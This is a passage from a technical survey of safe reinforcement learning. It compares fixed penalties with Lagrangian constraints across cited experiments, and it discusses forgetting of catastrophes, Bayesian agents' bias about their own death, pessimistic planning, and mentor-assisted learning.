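Tessler and colleagues' convergence proof relies on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, with steps that shrink relative to the policy's, so that the agent has nearly adapted to each multiplier value before it changes. On six simulated robots with a 25% limit on average motor torque, their final policies met the limit in three cases and exceeded it by at most 1.7 percentage points in the others.

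Stooke and colleagues note that when the multiplier adjusts slowly, the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. The one-choice example shows another problem with slow adjustment. As its steps shrink, the multiplier approaches 10, but at 10 every policy scores the same, so nothing in the score keeps the agent gambling one time in ten.

A designer could save every policy from training and pick one at random for each run. In the one-choice example, this gives the right average, but each run uses either a fully reckless policy or a fully cautious one. Storing thousands of large neural networks is impractical, and Moskovitz and colleagues point out that averaging the networks' parameters doesn't work.

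Their method, ReLOAD, changes the updates so that the last policy itself converges. Each update follows twice the current gradient (the direction of fastest improvement) minus the previous one, instead of the current gradient alone. This bends the path inwards, so that it reaches the solution instead of circling it. They prove convergence for constrained MDPs and report that the method also works with neural networks.

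If this correction is applied only to the multiplier, it is the same as PID control with K_P equal to K_I and no derivative term. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that correcting only the multiplier's updates or only the policy's isn't always enough, so both have to be corrected. That makes ReLOAD harder to add to existing software than PID control, which doesn't change the agent's learning algorithm. Stooke and colleagues got good results without changing the policy's updates, but they used proportional gains much larger than their integral gains.

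Ding and colleagues prove a convergence rate for two methods that adjust the policy and the multiplier at the same pace. One uses the same kind of correction as ReLOAD. The other adds a small bonus for randomness and a term that pulls the multiplier towards zero, both scaled by a number τ. With the bonus, the agent's probability of gambling changes smoothly with the multiplier instead of jumping from 1 to 0, so a policy that gambles one time in ten can be the unique best response.

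Pulling the multiplier λ toward zero makes training settle where the cost exceeds the limit by τ × λ. In the one-choice example with τ = 0.0001, the final policy fails 1.1% of the time instead of 1%. The designer can correct for this by aiming for 0.9%, and Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable margin can eliminate the violation in the final policy.

The guarantee also requires an upper bound on the multiplier, which Ding and colleagues derive from how far the safest known policy stays below the threshold. If that slack is ξ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is 1/((1 − γ)ξ). The slack can't be larger than the threshold, so with a threshold of one in a million and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the bound is at least 100 million, which gives the designer little practical guidance.

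### Letting the agent see the budget or the price

Another group of methods shows the agent how much of its cost budget it has used in the current run, so it can take risks early and become careful later. *Saute RL* (2022) does this by adding the remaining budget to the state. In a simulated driving task, the agent's average cost was 0.22, against 16.65 for a standard multiplier method, and at least 99% of its runs had no cost at all. The remaining runs must therefore have cost at least 22 on average, so the low overall average conceals rare, severe failures.

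Moghimi and Ávila Pires combine this record with a separate multiplier for each budget. Their agent did better than every comparison method on all sixteen navigation tasks they tried, and at least as well on six tasks with speed limits. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, however, seeing the spent budget doesn't help the agent, because none of the budget is spent until the catastrophe has already happened.

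Another option is to let the agent observe the multiplier and have the algorithm keep updating it after training. The agent can then alternate between policies during use, so it doesn't matter that no single policy is right. But the algorithm has to observe real outcomes to update the multiplier. In the one-choice example, each catastrophe would raise the multiplier by 0.99η and each run without one would lower it by 0.01η. The agent would gamble until it caused a catastrophe, typically after about ten runs, and then play safe for about 90. It would meet its limit of one catastrophe per hundred runs by responding to catastrophes after they happened.

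### How the remedies compare now

PID control was a clear improvement in Stooke and colleagues' own tests, but later comparisons are less favourable. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID and the standard rule, even after considerable tuning. PID had a lower average cost on the driving task (13.72 against 16.65), but its worst 1% of runs were worse.

In the largest of these comparisons, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made 2,480 training runs on four navigation tasks and four walking or running tasks with a speed limit. They first mapped the trade-off between return and cost with 25 fixed multiplier values. They then compared the standard rule with PID at two cost limits per task, repeating each run with ten random seeds.

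Neither rule was consistently better. The average cost at the end of training exceeded the limit in 4 of 16 cases with the standard rule and in 7 of 16 with PID. The largest overrun relative to the limit was on a navigation task with a limit of 10, where PID averaged 27.5. Individual runs often exceeded the limit even when the average did not. On a running task with a limit of 25, for example, the standard rule averaged 22.3, with a standard deviation of 15.1 between runs.

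These results don't rule out a benefit from PID, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with a proportional gain of 0.0001 and no derivative term. Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, so the newer study provides little evidence about strong damping. It does show how a common setting performs, and that testing a method at only one limit can give a misleading ranking. The costs are averages over the last 5% of training, which can hide oscillation within a run.

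Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that both the standard rule and PID still oscillate and react late. They instead use a controller designed to estimate and cancel disturbances. It reduced the number of violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examine solving for the multiplier λ exactly instead of adjusting it in small steps. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the exact solution is the highest allowed value whenever the policy exceeds its limit and zero whenever the policy is below it. They change the objective so that the best λ can lie between these extremes, and find it with a short numerical search. Their agents kept average cost within the limit in all six settings tested. In several settings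 of HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see through a simulated camera, the agents also earned more reward at lower cost than the human baseline.

### Language models

Developers of language models face the same choice when they want answers that are both helpful and harmless. Safe RLHF, an early constrained method, scores helpfulness and harm separately. It trains the model to be helpful while keeping the average harm score below a threshold, and it adjusts the multiplier on the harm score during training.

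*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shortens this process. It starts from a model already trained with the multiplier fixed at 2, then adjusts the multiplier for only 20 steps of 16 examples each, which takes less than an hour. The multiplier rose while the model's harm score was above the threshold and fell once the score was below it. The short run leaves little time for oscillation, but it depends on the fixed multiplier already being reasonable.

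The paper set the threshold to 1.495 because this value balanced helpfulness and harmlessness well. A harm score of 1.495 from a neural network has no concrete meaning, unlike a rate of one fall in a hundred, which a hospital can interpret. The developers therefore chose the threshold much as others choose a penalty, by trying several values and comparing the results. A limit on the average score also lets many harmless answers compensate for a few very harmful ones.

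The theory also offers less support here. *L3Ms* (2024) points out that the standard conditions for recognising a solution with multipliers are sufficient only for convex problems, and training a language model is far from convex. A multiplier can still show which constraints matter most, since its value should be zero for any constraint the model meets by a margin.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) deals with the averaging problem by giving every training example its own limit and multiplier. The method updates only the multipliers of examples in the current batch, using errors that training already computes, so it needs no extra passes through the model. Each multiplier therefore stays fixed until its example comes up again, and the limits cover only the training examples, not the questions users ask later.

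## Penalties and constraints compared in experiments

Few published experiments train a penalised agent and a constrained agent on the same task, and in most of those the agents also differ in some other way. Penalties do better in some trials and constraints in others.

### Four simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues tested their calculated penalty on a hopping robot, a running "half-cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each robot received reward for moving forward, minus a small amount for effort. A run ended when the robot fell over or, for the half-cheetah, when its head touched the ground. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus that the standard hopper, ant and humanoid tasks give for every step the robot stays up, so that the reward no longer contained a hidden incentive for safety.

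Thomas and colleagues compared a penalised agent with four alternatives, training each agent five times. The first alternative put a Lagrange multiplier on risk, and the second used Tessler and colleagues' method. The third switched to a separate recovery policy when the predicted risk was too high, and the fourth combined a multiplier with a filter that rejected risky actions. The penalised agent earned about as much reward as the alternatives or more, with far fewer failures. Thomas and colleagues present the results as curves, without a table of failure rates.

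The penalized agent also had the advantage of a learned model of how the robot moves, which it used to simulate ten steps ahead and learn from simulated falls. The constrained agents had no such model. An agent with the model but no penalty learned quickly but failed more often, so the penalty did help. But nobody trained an agent with both the model and a constraint, which would have shown whether a penalty works better than a constraint.

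The constrained agents' limits were also loose. Thomas and colleagues chose a discount factor (0.5 or 0.6) and a risk threshold (between 0.2 and 0.4) that suited the recovery method, then kept them for the other rivals. With a factor of 0.6, a fall that is certain to happen in four steps has a discounted risk of 0.13, which is below all of those thresholds, so an agent could meet its limit even when it was sure to fall.

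### A collision that ends the episode

Nangue Tasse and colleagues used Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks in which robots move among hazards. In the original version of their task, a small robot drives to a series of goals, and driving through a hazard adds to its cost but doesn't stop it. They made hitting a hazard end the episode with a reward of −1, which is closer to a catastrophe.

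All the agents used TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, or a variant of it. One agent replaced the −1 with a penalty that it estimated as it learned. Another used a Lagrange multiplier, and a third used constrained policy optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty from scratch at every policy update. The cost threshold was zero, and each agent had ten training runs. The constrained agents learned to collect reward quickly on risky routes that often ended in a collision. The agent with the estimated penalty collided far less often, but its returns were lower.

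This set-up is fair to constrained methods in theory, because a threshold of zero matches the penalty's goal, but it is hard for a multiplier, which rises slowly when an episode can add at most 1 to the cost. The software for both constrained agents came from Safety Gym's creators, who had tuned it for a limit of 25 in episodes where cost could build up over 1,000 steps. The agents behaved as they would if their multipliers were still too small at the end of training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that zero was the best threshold they found, but testing a higher starting multiplier would have been more useful.

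They repeated the experiment with a threshold of 25. The first collision ends the episode, so no policy can have a cost above 1, and a threshold of 25 rules out nothing. These runs therefore compare training with a penalty to training with no safety measure.

Another variant restored the original rule, under which the robot keeps driving after hitting a hazard, and charged the penalty at every unsafe step, although the penalty was designed for an event that can happen only once. The penalised agent was still safer than the constrained ones during training, but it struggled to earn reward.

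### What the Safety Gym benchmark compared

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and proposed constraints as the standard way to specify safety. They tested agents on 18 tasks, which combined three robots, three kinds of goal and two densities of hazard. The layout changed with every episode. The limit was 25 units of cost per episode, and each agent had three runs per task. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, as fractions of the result for PPO, another standard algorithm, trained without a safety signal.

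| Agent | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

None of the agents in this benchmark had a fixed penalty. The ones that beat CPO adjusted a Lagrange multiplier to meet a limit, so they were constrained methods too. Massiani and colleagues, however, cite the benchmark as evidence that penalty methods find safe policies and outperform constrained algorithms such as CPO. The confusion may come from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement, which calls the agents that beat CPO "Lagrangian penalized versions" of PPO and TRPO.

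The table in effect compares two ways of setting the penalty for a violation. Adjusting it gradually kept costs close to the limit. Recalculating it at each update, as CPO does, did not, and Ray and colleagues attribute this to errors in CPO's approximations. The result contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, whose lead author, Joshua Achiam, also co-wrote the benchmark.

Ray and colleagues take the opposite view of fixed penalties from the one Massiani and colleagues base on their results. They argue that a designer can't check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety, and that too severe a penalty may prevent an agent from learning anything. They cite three earlier papers that observed such problems, but their own experiments don't test the claim.

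### Fixed penalties against multipliers

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*. A simulated car had to reach a corner of a square arena four metres wide, and the shortest path crossed a forbidden circle in the middle. They trained each agent ten times and measured safety over 100 episodes.

| Method | Average return | Episodes without a violation |
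|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 46.38 ± 20.37 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive method | 13.37 ± 4.61 | 85.5% |
| Large fixed penalty | −2.10 ± 8.49 | 100% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 2.84 ± 2.34 | 100% |
| Learned safety filter | 7.08 ± 3.37 | 100% |

The fixed-penalty and multiplier agents were equally safe, and the multiplier agent earned a slightly higher return. With ten runs each, the difference of 4.9 is less than twice its standard error of about 2.8, so it could be due to chance. Both agents earned less than 10% of the unprotected agent's return.

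Sue and colleagues designed a filter that combines a penalty with a ban on some actions. It uses one value function for the task and another for safety. The safety function uses a penalty that grows with time, to cancel the effect of discounting. When the task policy picks an action whose safety value is below a threshold, the filter substitutes the safest action. In theory the threshold should be zero, but Sue and colleagues chose 67.38 after a search over settings, so this method also required tuning.

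A large penalty did much worse than either a Lagrange multiplier or no penalty in *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025). A team of agents had to collect data and then move to their final locations. The study used PPO to train each of three versions 30 times, across ten random seeds and three groups of settings. With a Lagrange multiplier on the final condition, the team averaged 18.1 steps. It averaged 27.8 with no penalty for missing the condition, and 105.8 with a large penalty for every unsuccessful run.

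Missing a final location is not a catastrophe, but the result shows that a large penalty can be worse than none. A plausible reason is that untrained agents nearly always fail, so almost every early run receives the same huge penalty and the agents get little information about which runs were better.

### Penalties for exceeding a budget

In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) let the agent observe its accumulated cost, and they penalise only runs that exceed the limit. Like Sue and colleagues, they increase the penalty over time to offset discounting.

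One of their tests was a grid of 64 squares with pits. Reaching the goal added 100 to the reward, each step subtracted 1, and each pit added between 1 and 1.5 to a separate cost with a limit of 2. Over five runs, their two agents met the limit after about 1,000 episodes. A constrained method from Chow and colleagues earned more reward, but its cost was more than twice the limit. Another constrained method was the slowest to settle and never met the limit. The comparison included no method that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier.

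The penalty in these experiments also varied. It started high and fell by 5% whenever no recent episode had exceeded the limit, until it reached a floor set by the designer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value and the floor may need tuning for each task. One of their agents also avoided actions with a predicted cost above the limit, so the penalty alone doesn't explain that agent's results.

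In a separate test of fixed penalties, weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while a weight of 0.001 had almost no effect. This fits the theorem that the exact size doesn't matter once a penalty is large enough. But a weight of 10 is modest when the goal is worth 100, so the test doesn't show what an oversized penalty does.

### Newer comparisons

Recent studies mostly compare new methods with constrained ones. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which aims to satisfy hard constraints, compares its method with ten algorithms, all designed for constrained problems. It highlights the best return only among methods that are safe at least 50% of the time, a very low standard for avoiding catastrophes.

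*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares overriding unsafe choices with penalizing them. Its agents control simulated machines and choose how long to wait between control updates. A checker predicts whether a choice would be unsafe one step ahead. In one version the checker overrides the unsafe choice, and in the other a Lagrange multiplier turns the same prediction into a penalty on the reward. The override prevented all violations by construction. The penalized agent had violation rates of up to 35.4% on a quadrotor, and 59.35% at the end of training. It also performed worse at the task, since even the best versions saved during training had average intervals between updates 21–52% shorter than with the override.

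On a pendulum, the final violation rate with the multiplier averaged 43.5%, with a standard deviation of 48.6 percentage points. A standard deviation that large means that individual runs violated the constraint either almost always or almost never, so the average does not describe any of the trained agents.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) also restrict actions in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. They first train a backup policy that steers the robot into a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. The main policy may then choose only actions after which the backup policy can still steer the robot into that region. On a lane-keeping task and a looping manoeuvre with a quadrotor, the method was 100% safe and outperformed every method they compared it with. The guarantee requires exact equations for the robot's motion, with no randomness.

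### How many failures the agents needed

All these agents trained in simulators that undo each failure. In Safety Gym, an agent that exactly met its limit throughout 10 million training steps would have 250,000 unsafe steps. The four-legged robot trained for ten times as long and could have had 2.5 million unsafe steps. Such experiments can measure how fast a method learns to avoid frequent harms, how much reward it gives up, and how many times it fails before it learns.

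These experiments provide much less evidence about rare catastrophes. If Sue and colleagues tested each of their ten cars for 100 episodes, each method's perfect safety score comes from 1,000 episodes and is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

The trials also don't isolate the choice between a penalty and a constraint. A direct test would train one algorithm with many fixed penalties and many constraint limits, then compare returns at equal failure rates. Spoor and colleagues came closest by testing 25 fixed multipliers, but they covered small harms that an agent can repeat. The published results on catastrophes that end the run are too few and too mixed to rank the two methods.

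### What an oversized penalty does to learning

Massiani and colleagues proved that once a penalty is large enough, raising it further doesn't change the best policy, but their theorem doesn't cover how long an agent will take to find that policy. Thomas and colleagues found that larger penalties led to fewer failures but slower progress on the task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues saw the same pattern on a small grid with lava, where they tested penalties between 0 and 5 and averaged the results over 70 runs. Small penalties led the agent into the lava, and large ones lengthened training.

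One cause is how neural networks learn values. Training usually minimises the squared error, so each example changes the network in proportion to how wrong its prediction was. Suppose ordinary errors are about 1 and an unexpected catastrophe produces an error of 10,000. In a batch of 256 examples, the catastrophe has about 40 times as much influence as the other 255 combined. That one batch can disrupt what the network has learned about ordinary rewards, as the rare large numbers did in van Hasselt and colleagues' experiment. Ni and colleagues warn that a very large bonus for success can cause the same instability.

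A large penalty can also teach an agent to stand still. Suppose an untrained robot earns 50 for each attempt to walk but falls in one attempt out of five. With a penalty of 100 per fall, an attempt is worth 50 − 20 = 30 on average, so the robot keeps trying. With a penalty of 10,000, an attempt is worth −1,950, while standing still is worth 0. Walking is the best policy under either penalty, because a skilled robot would never fall and would earn 50 each time. But under the larger penalty, the robot stops practising before it learns to walk well. The theorem applies to policies the agent could eventually follow, but an agent that is still learning has to choose among those it can carry out now.

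Constrained agents can also get little or no reward. In Safety Gym, PPO with a multiplier had an average return of 0.0 on the four-legged robot's tasks, and TRPO with a multiplier got 5% of unconstrained PPO's return. Both kept close to the cost limit. Unconstrained agents learned to walk, so the robot wasn't too hard to control.

### Disasters that the agent forgets

An agent that learns to avoid a catastrophe may later forget what it learned. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games. DQN trains its network on a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. If the buffer holds the latest million steps, then after a million steps without a catastrophe it contains no examples of one. As the network trains on other states, its estimates for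 the dangerous ones drift, and eventually the agent enters them again.

A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the examples that included the penalty are gone. An agent that stores a separate value for each state in a table avoids this problem because updating one entry doesn't change the others. Lipton and colleagues showed that DQN kept returning to catastrophic states even in a toy problem with a one-dimensional state and two actions, and found similar behaviour in a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart.

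Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and the program keeps every dangerous state, which is practical because there are few of them. The agent subtracts this probability, multiplied by a "fear factor" λ, from the value of each state it might enter. On the toy problems, agents with this addition learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely. In Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, the agent scored higher in both *Seaquest* and *Asteroids* and lost fewer lives in *Asteroids*.

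The second network has to flag danger early enough for the agent to avoid it. When it looked only a few steps ahead, it flagged states where disaster was already unavoidable, and the method didn't seem to help. Training was also more stable when the fear factor increased gradually.

A large fear factor can make even the best policy worse, unlike a penalty on the catastrophe itself. It penalizes the agent for being near danger, where a good policy may sometimes have to go. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, a fear factor of λ lowers the agent's average reward per step by at most λε. With an ε of 1% and a fear factor of 10, the loss could be as much as 0.1 per step, a tenth of the highest possible reward.

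A constraint doesn't prevent forgetting either, because a network that predicts cost from recent experience loses the same examples. Ray and colleagues point out that standard agents without a replay buffer must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. A permanent record of disasters could help both penalised and constrained agents, but only after the first disaster.

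## When the agent does not know where the catastrophes are

The agents in those experiments could learn about disasters by causing them, because a simulator undid each one. A robot in a real building can't learn that way. Suppose it has two buttons and doesn't know which is which. One earns 1 per step while the robot keeps pressing it. The other puts the robot into a state that earns nothing forever. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an example like this to show that no algorithm can do well in every environment, since any rule for choosing a button fails under one of the two possible wirings. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The bad state is a trap, meaning that an agent that enters it can never reach a good outcome again.

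Learning theory mostly avoids this problem. Many proofs assume that the agent can recover from any mistake or that it restarts at regular intervals. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from its present position, so a robot that has fallen down the stairs counts as a success if it then does as well as possible from where it landed. Kosoy points out that algorithms built for such guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

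### A penalty and a limit under uncertainty

With no information about the buttons, the robot can only guess. Usually an agent has some information. A Bayesian agent, such as AIXI, expresses it as a prior, a starting weight for each world it might be in. It updates the weights from experience and chooses the policy π with the highest average return across those worlds:

maximise Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

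Here w(ν) is the agent's current belief in world ν, and V(π, ν) is the return of the policy in that world, including any penalty.

Suppose the delivery robot knows that the slow route is safe and believes that each untried route has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a trap. With a penalty of 100,000, the first trip along a new route carries an expected penalty of 10, so the robot refuses any route from which it expects to gain less than that. Suppose one route has a one-in-five chance of earning 0.9 per step instead of the slow route's 0.5, and the robot can go back to the slow route if the new one isn't better. At a discount factor of 0.99, success is worth an extra 40, so the expected gain from trying the route is about 8. Since this is less than 10, the robot never tries the route and never learns whether it is good.

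A constraint with a threshold of zero is stricter still. As long as the robot is certain that the slow route is safe, staying there forever is a feasible policy. But if every action might be a trap, including standing still, every policy carries some risk and none is feasible. A positive threshold allows the robot a limited amount of exploration. With a threshold of 0.001 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a trap on each new route, it can try ten new routes, and it will choose the most promising ones.

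| Chance that a new route is a trap | Expected penalty per new route, K = 100,000 | New routes allowed by a limit of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | None, or one with probability 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 1,000 |

The penalty also limits exploration, though less visibly. The robot can gain at most 50 by leaving the slow route, and each trip on a new route carries an expected loss of 10. Its best plan therefore includes at most about five new routes on average, with later trips counting for less.

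Both columns depend on a guessed trap probability. A penalised agent responds only to the probability multiplied by the penalty, so a prior that is a hundred times too low has the same effect as a penalty that is a hundred times too small. The constrained agent meets its limit only on average over the worlds in its prior. If real traps are a hundred times more common than in its prior, its ten trips carry a risk of nearly 10% instead of 0.1%.

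If the designer resets the budget after every ten safe trips, the risk accumulates, as it does with a limit on each mission. A thousand resets would allow 10,000 trips, with a 63% chance of entering a trap along the way.

The total risk also depends on how the routes' risks are correlated. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all the new routes are traps, and otherwise none of them are, one safe trip proves that the rest are safe. The robot can therefore explore the whole building with a total risk of 1 in 10,000.

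Some algorithms satisfy constraints that the agent doesn't know in advance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes two. Both require the agent to observe the costs and restart periodically. The agent must also start with a policy that keeps costs strictly below the constraint thresholds, which is impossible if a threshold is zero.

### Why an agent can't learn from its own death

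The only evidence an agent can use about its own death is that it has survived so far, so experience can't correct a prior that understates the risk. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the fast route is perfectly safe and that each step on it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a fall. A fall would show that the route is dangerous, but the robot could make no more decisions afterwards. Each step without a fall makes the safe hypothesis more likely. After 1,000 such steps, the robot's belief that the route is dangerous has dropped from 50% to 27%, and after 5,000 to 0.7%.

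This reasoning is correct. If half of a large group of robots were on safe routes and half on dangerous ones, 73% of those still upright after 1,000 steps would be on safe routes. But 37% of the robots on dangerous routes also last that long, and each of them assigns a 73% probability to its route being safe.

Martin and colleagues prove a general version for Bayesian agents such as AIXI. They compare the true world, in which the agent can die, with a safe twin. The twin has no chance of death, and the probabilities of all other observations are scaled up to fill the gap. As long as the agent lives, its belief in the true world relative to the twin never rises, and it falls each time the agent survives a step that could have killed it. For AIXI they also prove that the estimated chance of dying on the next step, along the path it actually takes, tends to zero whatever the true chance is.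 (Where death is certain sooner or later, no agent lives to reach that limit, but its relative belief in the danger still declines on the way.)

The effect depends on the agent's exposure to the risk. In another example from the same paper, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence about jumping and goes on believing that a jump might kill it. It becomes sure only that it won't die on its present path.

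Wyeth and Hutter question whether AIXI's missing probability should be equated with death. Their doubts don't affect the robot example, which requires only ordinary probabilities and an agent that stops learning when it fails.

Neither a penalty nor a constraint corrects the bias, because both use the agent's own estimate of the danger. With a penalty of 5,000 and even odds on the two hypotheses, the robot stays on the slow route. If a technician then drives it along the fast route for a little over 2,100 steps without a fall, the probability it assigns to the danger drops below 11% and it starts taking that route by itself. Records from other robots would help, provided they include robots that fell.

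### Planning for the worst

A designer can stop lucky steps from wearing away a penalty by having the agent ignore how likely the bad outcomes are. The pessimistic values that Thomas and colleagues combine with their calculated penalty C have this effect. The agent computes them by repeating a worst-case update:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · min over s′ of [ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, s′ ranges over every next state possible under the agent's model, and a′ ranges over the actions available in s′.

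C doesn't have to grow as a fall becomes less likely, because the update gives a one-in-a-million outcome the same weight as a likely one. But the designer still has to set C and decide how implausible an outcome must be to be left out of the model. If every action could lead to a trap under the model, the safety guarantee no longer applies.

That guarantee covers only deterministic worlds, but in an appendix Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to stochastic ones. An action counts as safe if the agent can keep its probability of ever failing below p. They assume that any other action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next. A penalty can separate the two kinds of action only if qγᴴ is greater than p. Yet they also say that q can't exceed p, and if so, no penalty can separate them.

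The extension can be made to work if no action has a risk between the two levels. With rewards from 0 to 1, a discount factor of 0.99, H = 10, p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, a penalty C of about 1.24 is enough. The penalty is small because the designer has already chosen to treat every risk below 1% as safe.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the worst case to whole worlds instead of next states. The agent keeps the worlds it currently considers most probable, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β. It then picks the policy whose lowest expected return across those worlds is highest. Suppose the robot gives 90% probability to a world where a door opens onto a shortcut, 9% to one where it opens onto a cupboard, and 1% to one where it opens onto a lift shaft. If β is 0.95, the robot ignores the lift shaft. If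 β is 0.995, it keeps all three worlds, and the worst case for opening the door is a fall.

An agent like this would seldom try anything new, so it can defer to a mentor, either a person or a trusted program. It always defers when every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Otherwise, it is more likely to defer the more the mentor might outperform the pessimistic policy. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero.

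Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened, such as an explosion in a plant that has never had one. The agent's possible worlds include one that matches the real world exactly until the explosion and gives a reward of zero for ever after. Nothing the agent observes before an explosion can distinguish the two, so the gloomy world keeps its weight relative to the real one, just as AIXI's fear of the cliff persists. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the gloomy world, causing an explosion has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it ever causes the first explosion itself is at most

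(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is its initial belief in the real world, and c is its initial belief in the gloomy world divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a β of 0.9999999 keeps this probability below 1%.

The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty or define a catastrophe. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and zero is low enough because the agent never averages it with anything better. But the designer must still set β, the threshold for how much of its own belief the agent may ignore. The right value can't be calculated without knowing c and w, although letting the mentor act alone for a while first can increase w.

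The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid the first explosion may also avoid the first use of a better process. The proofs assume that the real world is among those the agent considers, and that the rewards it actually receives stay above some positive minimum. Protection against a catastrophe requires a mentor who won't cause it. Computing the agent's beliefs is feasible only for very simple sets of worlds. Cohen and Hutter mention a 2003 study in which Gaskett found that planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

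### Asking for help

Kosoy gives the agent a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how an advisor would act in it. At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it lets the advisor act and learns from the result. It deletes any hypothesis whose probability drops below a cutoff η.

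The advisor must never enter a trap, and must take the best long-term action with at least some minimum probability. Kosoy (2017) introduced this condition in an earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, and conceded that it is unrealistic for humans. The condition also makes the model unsuitable for studying AI that prevents catastrophes, because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid them all.

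With such an advisor, the agent's average loss compared with the best policy is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), which shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The number of requests for help grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so an agent that looks 100 times further ahead needs only about three times as many. The guarantee against traps is much weaker at realistic settings. Even ignoring the constants, a loss bound of one in a million requires 1 − γ to be about 10⁻²⁴. The designer sets no penalty or risk limit but must choose the cutoff η. A higher cutoff makes the agent more likely to delete the true hypothesis and then walk into a trap that the hypothesis predicted.

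In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues drop the list of hypotheses and change the objective. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, the agent tries to maximise

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is its chance of getting through all T steps. No penalty is necessary because nothing competes with survival, as when safety has absolute priority. The agent never observes these chances. It learns only what a mentor would do in the situations where it asks.

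They prove that asking the mentor for help isn't enough by itself. Suppose situations lie along a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and half that on average. The mentor always knows the safe action, but an answer in one section tells the agent nothing about the next. An agent that asks a few hundred questions has to guess almost everywhere, and half of its guesses are wrong. The risks add up, so its chance of surviving a million steps is below 1 in 100,000. In general, as the number of steps T grows, any agent that asks on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

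The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy is simple enough that standard algorithms could learn it if mistakes were harmless. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, and follows the prediction if the mentor has already chosen that action in a situation within a distance ε of the present one. Otherwise it asks the mentor. Plaut and colleagues assume that repeating the mentor's action from one situation in another is riskier than the mentor's own choice there by at most L times the distance between the two situations. Following a wrong prediction therefore adds a risk of at most Lε. If ε is chosen to suit the number of steps T, the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks both tend to zero as T grows.

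The 2025 follow-up by Plaut and colleagues sets ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million steps and one dimension, ε is 0.001. The designer can calculate this threshold from T and n without deciding how bad a catastrophe is or how much risk to allow. The actual risk still depends on L, which the designer may not know. The agent also needs help much more often as the number of dimensions grows. Ignoring constants, over a million steps it asks on about 3% of them in one dimension and about 53% in ten.

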